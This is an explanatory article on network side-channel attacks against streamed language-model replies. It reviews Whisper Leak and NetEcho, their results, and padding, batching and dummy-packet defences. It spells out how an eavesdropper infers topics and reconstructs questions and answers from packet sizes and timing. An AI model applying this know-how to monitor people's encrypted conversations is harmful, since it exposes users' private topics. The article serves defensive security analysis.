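Cloudflare's claim that the attacker "essentially loses the required input signal" is true of the exact token lengths in one reply, but averaging over repeated replies removes the effect of random padding. The padding doesn't change the number or timing of messages, so an observer can still see which tokens arrived together.

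### Whisper Leak

Whisper Leak, an attack that McDonald and Bar Or published in November 2025, uses packet sizes and timing to try to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from many others. They tested it on 28 models from commercial providers.

The sensitive topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added extra spaces to the prompts, which kept the providers' caches from matching repeated text. They trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings and tested them on 20 wordings that had not appeared in training.

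The results are reported as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a classifier that ranks every conversation about the topic above all the rest scores 100%. Random guessing scores about 50% here, because nearly half of the recordings were about money laundering.

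Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. The table shows eight services, with the best result of the three classifiers for each kind of data.

| Service | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 1 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 1 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
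| Qwen2.5 Turbo from Alibaba | 4.4 | 98.9% | 71.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

When a service sends each token in its own message, packet sizes alone are nearly always enough for the attack, and timing adds little. On Gemini, timing alone works almost as well as both signals together, so even perfect padding of packet sizes would barely lower the attack's score. On Claude 3 Haiku, combining the two signals adds 11 percentage points.

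Timing alone gave scores between 57.6% and 85.4% across all 28 models. None of these is still a leading model in late 2026. McDonald and Bar Or recorded all the main results before any provider responded to their warning.

### Finding one conversation in 10,000

Someone monitoring a whole network would rarely see the sensitive topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mixture with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, projected precision was 100% when the classifier caught 5% to 20% of the target conversations, and for eight of those models it was still 100% when the classifier caught half.

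These projections rest on few recordings. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 background questions, a fifth of the total. A classifier that raises no false alarms among them has a projected precision of 100%, but a single false alarm lowers this to 10.5% if the classifier catches half of the targets. Four of the models have exactly that figure.

No false alarms occurred in 2,340 questions, but at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, a classifier that caught 20% of the targets would raise about 65 false alarms for every correct one. The evidence is therefore consistent with both that outcome and almost perfect surveillance. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projections conservatively.

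Measured by mutual information, even a perfect version of this attack would look harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, whether a given conversation is about it has an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits, so the average leak per conversation cannot be larger than that. Yet the attack would expose everyone who asked about the topic.

More recordings would help the attacker. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Azure, and every classifier's score rose with the amount of training data. Scores were slightly lower at high temperatures, which make word choice more random, but the difference was not statistically significant. Temperature mattered far more in the laboratory attacks by Wei and colleagues, perhaps because those attacks had to recognise one exact question instead of a general topic.

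### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. They measured random padding on Azure by recording traffic with and without it over the same period, and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. The table gives their summary results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences worked poorly on it.

| Defence | Score without | Score with | Cost |
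|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, live on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | More bytes per message |
| Five tokens per message, simulated | 98.2% | 94.8% | Delay while a group fills |
| Dummy packets, simulated | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

The effect of the padding is about as large as the difference between two rounds of data collection. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Azure with no defence. Recording traffic with and without padding in parallel makes the comparison fair, and the small drop shows that an attacker can still learn a lot from timing and the total amount of data.

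In the simulation, groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and McDonald and Bar Or could not explain why. On the example server, a group of five takes about 67 ms to fill on easy text and 133 ms on hard text, a delay few readers would notice. The simulation grouped tokens by number, which left the filling time visible.

Commercial services that already send several tokens per message revealed more than the simulation would suggest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models averaged 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 6, and the attack scored 91%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sends a 300-token answer in only five or six messages, yet the attack scored 83.5%.

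The way these services group tokens may partly explain why they still leak information. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that the providers group tokens to reduce the number of network messages, not for security. Message sizes reveal the model's speed if a service sends whatever tokens are ready at regular intervals, but not if every message holds exactly five tokens, as in a simulation. In the laboratory attacks, grouping a few verification steps together also left much of the signal.

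The third defence sends dummy packets at random moments and imitates the sizes of real ones. It hides sizes better than timing. For Grok 3 mini, the score from sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1%, while the score from timing fell only from 70.4% to 66.7%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the dummy packets made no real difference to either score.

McDonald and Bar Or prefer dummy packets to a constant rate because dummy packets do not delay any tokens. That is a weak argument against a fast clock. On the example server, a 10 ms clock causes about as much traffic as the dummy packets and barely delays the tokens, and it also evens out the timing within the stream. But nobody has run the Whisper Leak classifiers on a constant-rate stream, so this comparison covers only traffic and delay.

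### Seven ways to deploy a model

Many people use a language model through another company's application, which may not preserve the model provider's defences. *NetEcho*, published in October 2025, sorts the common arrangements into seven scenarios and finds full defences in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. These chatbots group tokens and pad the packets to several thousand bytes, and the paper's attack did not target them.

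The other six scenarios have weaker protection or none:

- DeepSeek's own chatbot sends each token in a separate packet, without padding.
- DeepSeek's API, the interface for other companies' software, puts one to three tokens in a packet.
- The GPT-4o API nearly always puts two tokens in a packet.
- A chatbot that another company builds on GPT receives grouped tokens from OpenAI, but sends them on to the user one at a time.
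- A chatbot built on a service with padding loses the padding in the same way.
- A model server such as vLLM sends all the tokens from one verification step together.

For the last two, *NetEcho* used its own vLLM server with speculative decoding, since few companies offered such a setup. The prompts were medical cases and legal clauses, with ten possible topics in each set, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier used the number of tokens that arrived together, either alone or with their lengths. Each cell gives the accuracy for medical topics, then legal topics.

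| Service | Token counts only | Counts and lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 73.3%, 54.5% | 98.2%, 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6%, 53.8% | 93.7%, 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0%, 10.1% | 73.0%, 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT | 11.2%, 10.5% | 92.0%, 89.2% |
| vLLM chatbot, drafts of six tokens | 77.7%, 64.9% | 91.6%, 89.6% |
| vLLM API, drafts of three tokens | 76.5%, 60.9% | 87.4%, 85.6% |

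In the two GPT rows, grouping in pairs lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points on medical topics and 8.5 on legal ones, but only for users who receive the pairs directly. For DeepSeek, the API's grouping lowers accuracy by less than 5 points.

*NetEcho* found that padding reduced the attack's accuracy to about what token counts alone allow, so the token-count column shows roughly how accurate the attack would be after padding. Accuracy would be close to guessing for the GPT-based chatbot, but the attacker would still identify 73% of the medical topics for DeepSeek's. If the ten topics are equally likely, padding would reduce the min-entropy leakage from DeepSeek's chatbot only from 3.3 bits to 2.9.

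On the vLLM server, token counts vary only because of speculative decoding, so the leak of about 3 of the possible 3.3 bits about the medical topic came from the acceptance pattern. If an API sends each step's tokens in one packet, padding packets to a fixed size would also hide the counts.

An application that forwards tokens can also undo constant-rate release. If the provider uses a 10 ms clock and the application discards the empty messages before passing the text on, the user's connection shows gaps wherever the model had no token ready. A 40 ms clock would hide the timing better in this case, because it has no empty messages until the answer ends. With either clock, the application would have to pad the tokens again.

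### How much of a conversation NetEcho recovers

*NetEcho* goes further than finding the topic and tries to reconstruct both the question and the answer. It works in four stages:

1. The attacker sends thousands of prompts to the same service and records the traffic.
2. A search model finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
3. A local language model writes an answer in the style of those examples, using only words whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
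4. A reasoning model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guesses to the service, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's and repeats the process up to three times.

The attack recovered 65% of the answers and 80% of the questions in the medical data, and 80% of the answers and 55% of the questions in the legal data, an average of 70%. Reconstructions were best for services where the attacker could see the length of every token. For legal answers, character-level similarity (where 1 means identical text) was 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot, 0.71 for its API and 0.49 for the GPT-4o API.

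The 70% is a similarity score that combines characters, phrases and meaning, not the share of each conversation that the attacker could read. Unrelated texts of the same type can score high. Before any reconstruction, the recorded examples from the second stage already averaged about 60%, and about 80% for the medical questions, which all followed a template. Reconstruction raised the score most for legal answers from services that revealed single tokens.

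The reported 95% success rate warrants the same caution, because an attempt counted as successful if its similarity was at least 50%, and the recorded examples already exceeded that on average. The classifier's accuracy on topics is stronger evidence of a leak. In a larger test with 100 legal topics, it was right 92% of the time for the chatbot built on GPT and 80% for the API.

*NetEcho* also simulated dummy packets by inserting copies of real packets at random positions. Adding up to 20% dummy packets lowered the attack's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average. With as many dummy packets as real ones, accuracy on legal topics fell to 12% for the DeepSeek API and 39% for the chatbot built on GPT.

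This effect is much stronger than the one McDonald and Bar Or found at a similar or higher volume of dummy traffic. This may be because copied packets are harder to filter out, or because the NetEcho classifier needed more training data. The simulation's results were also erratic. On medical topics from the vLLM chatbot, the attack's accuracy was 69% with 1% dummy packets and 94% with 5%, although more dummy packets should have lowered it.

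### The September 2026 benchmark

The most recent large data set provides little evidence about the defences that providers use. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server and tested two countermeasures, neither of which changes how the server sends data. They measured whether an observer could still tell which of ten models was answering.

One countermeasure inserted extra instructions before and after the user's prompt, which reduced the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. The other changed the temperature, which reduced accuracy to between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the setting. If the ten models are equally likely, the inserted instructions reduced the min-entropy leakage only from 3.2 bits to 2.8. An attacker who collected new recordings under the changed settings might regain some of the lost accuracy.

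Pouryousef and colleagues discuss padding, token grouping, dummy packets and traffic shaping but test none of them. They conclude that a defence has to change the whole traffic profile.

In the benchmark, the size of the user's encrypted prompt also identified its category 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Requests for a summary were the easiest to spot, with a median of 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other categories were all below 300. The provider cannot stop this leak by changing its replies or the schedule on which it releases them. The user's own software would have to pad the prompt before sending it.

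### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning the providers of the 28 models in June 2025. By November, four companies had responded with a fix. Some others declined, and several never answered.

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Extra field named "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Fix without a published description |
| Mistral | September 2025 | Extra field named "p" |
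| Microsoft | October 2025 | Same kind of field as OpenAI, on Azure |

Microsoft says that OpenAI's field contains random text of variable length, that Azure copied the idea, and that Mistral's field has a similar effect. Cloudflare's padding has done the same thing since 2024.

OpenAI still offered the protection in late 2026. According to its API reference page *Get a model response*, the added characters "normalize payload sizes" and the field is on by default. The documentation for OpenAI's Ruby library lists the same option for the company's older chat interface. "Normalize" could mean that all messages end up the same size, which would protect better than random padding, but OpenAI does not give the resulting sizes.

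A company that builds an application on OpenAI's service can switch the field off to save bandwidth if it trusts the network between the application and OpenAI. The application's users may never learn that the company has done this.

The field also limits how far the GPT-4o results in *NetEcho* apply to the service today. The paper describes OpenAI's API as having no padding, so its results probably reflect traffic from before August 2025. Its traces came partly from the plain text of the answers, which would not include any added padding. A chatbot that unpacks the stream and sends its users single tokens would be exposed whether or not the API adds padding.

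### "No longer a practical risk"

Microsoft verified the change on Azure and concluded that it lowers the attack's effectiveness to levels it considers "no longer a practical risk". McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, make the same judgement about current attacks in their technical paper, but add that better methods could change it. They also state that none of the three defences they tested protects completely.

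Both statements can be true, because the practical risk depends on how rare the topic is. The classifier scored about as high on GPT-4o mini on Azure without padding in the main test as it did with padding in the later test, so the other results from the main test roughly indicate what padding still reveals. When the classifier caught 20% of the target conversations, its projected precision was 1.5%. An agency that monitored everyone would have to check about 65 innocent conversations for each one on the target topic.

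The same classifier is much more useful against someone already under suspicion. If one conversation in 100 were about the topic instead of one in 10,000, its precision would be about 60%. This estimate rests on only three false alarms in the test, so the true figure could be quite different. McDonald and Bar Or note that the risk could also grow if an observer combined results from many of one person's conversations.

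iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported that there was no sign of anyone having used the attack outside research. Since the attacker only listens, such use would leave no trace on the provider's servers.

Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN or turn off streaming. Turning off streaming still leaves the response's length exposed.

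### Does any provider release tokens at a constant rate?

None of the measures that Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft describe controls when messages leave the server. OpenAI's developer guide, *Streaming API responses*, explains the types of message in a stream and does not mention a fixed rate. OpenAI's entry on the obfuscation field covers only message sizes. Mistral's field, as Microsoft describes it, also hides only sizes, and what xAI changed is unknown.

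*NetEcho* found padding and grouping in its survey of commercial deployments, but lists no service with constant-rate release. It attributes the rarity of stronger defences to compatibility. Many applications expect replies in OpenAI's format, and a provider that adds fields or changes the protocol risks breaking them. This explains the slow spread of padding better than the lack of constant-rate release, which needs no new message format. Providers probably avoid constant-rate release more because customers would notice the lower speed.

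A provider could still pace its output without saying so. An outsider could check for this by testing whether the gaps between messages are equal for easy and hard text. If the pace were slow enough for the worst case, timing would reveal only the output's length. The Whisper Leak timing results suggest that most of the services tested in 2025 were not pacing their output.

### What outside measurements cannot explain

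A closed service may answer one question more smoothly than another for many reasons, and an observer sees only their combined effect. The large model may have accepted more drafted tokens. The server may also have had fewer other requests in the batch, found part of the prompt in its cache, or held text back until a content filter had checked it.

The timing scores for Whisper Leak reflect reply length as well as these causes. The classifiers received the gaps between messages as a list padded with zeros after the last gap, so the input also revealed how many messages a reply had. Questions about money laundering may produce answers of a characteristic length, in which case the classifier would identify them even on a server with no adaptive technique.

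The same model can also leak differently depending on who hosts it. For GPT-4o mini, attacks using only timing scored 76.7% on OpenAI's servers and 81.8% on Azure, while attacks using only sizes scored 98.6% and 93.2%. The two companies may use different hardware, grouping rules or drafting methods, but the recordings don't show which of these matters.

DeepSeek is the clearest commercial case, because the company has published that its model predicts several tokens at once. Its API packets mostly contain one to three tokens, as that method would produce, and the number in each packet reveals the topic. Speculative decoding probably causes much of this leak, though the web server could also influence which tokens share a packet.

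With GPT-4o, by contrast, token counts were useless to the attacker. *NetEcho* suggests, but cannot confirm, that OpenAI uses other optimisations or rearranges the packets on purpose. Soleimani and colleagues had exploited speculation-like patterns on ChatGPT. The difference could come from a change in the service, the interface or the measurement method. Packets that nearly always contain two tokens would hide the acceptance pattern even if the server used speculation for every reply.

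Full access to the server does not automatically show what causes timing differences. Pouryousef and colleagues controlled their own machine, but they note that their comparison of response timing between prompt categories cannot distinguish the time spent generating tokens from the effects of serving and packaging them.

Measuring how much speculation contributes to the timing leak requires running the same prompts under the same load with speculation on and off, then training a separate classifier on each set of recordings. Only the provider can do this for a closed service. Until it does, speculation could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the leak. A provider that disabled speculation based on outside measurements might lose the speed and remove little of the leak, because most of it came from the length of its answers.
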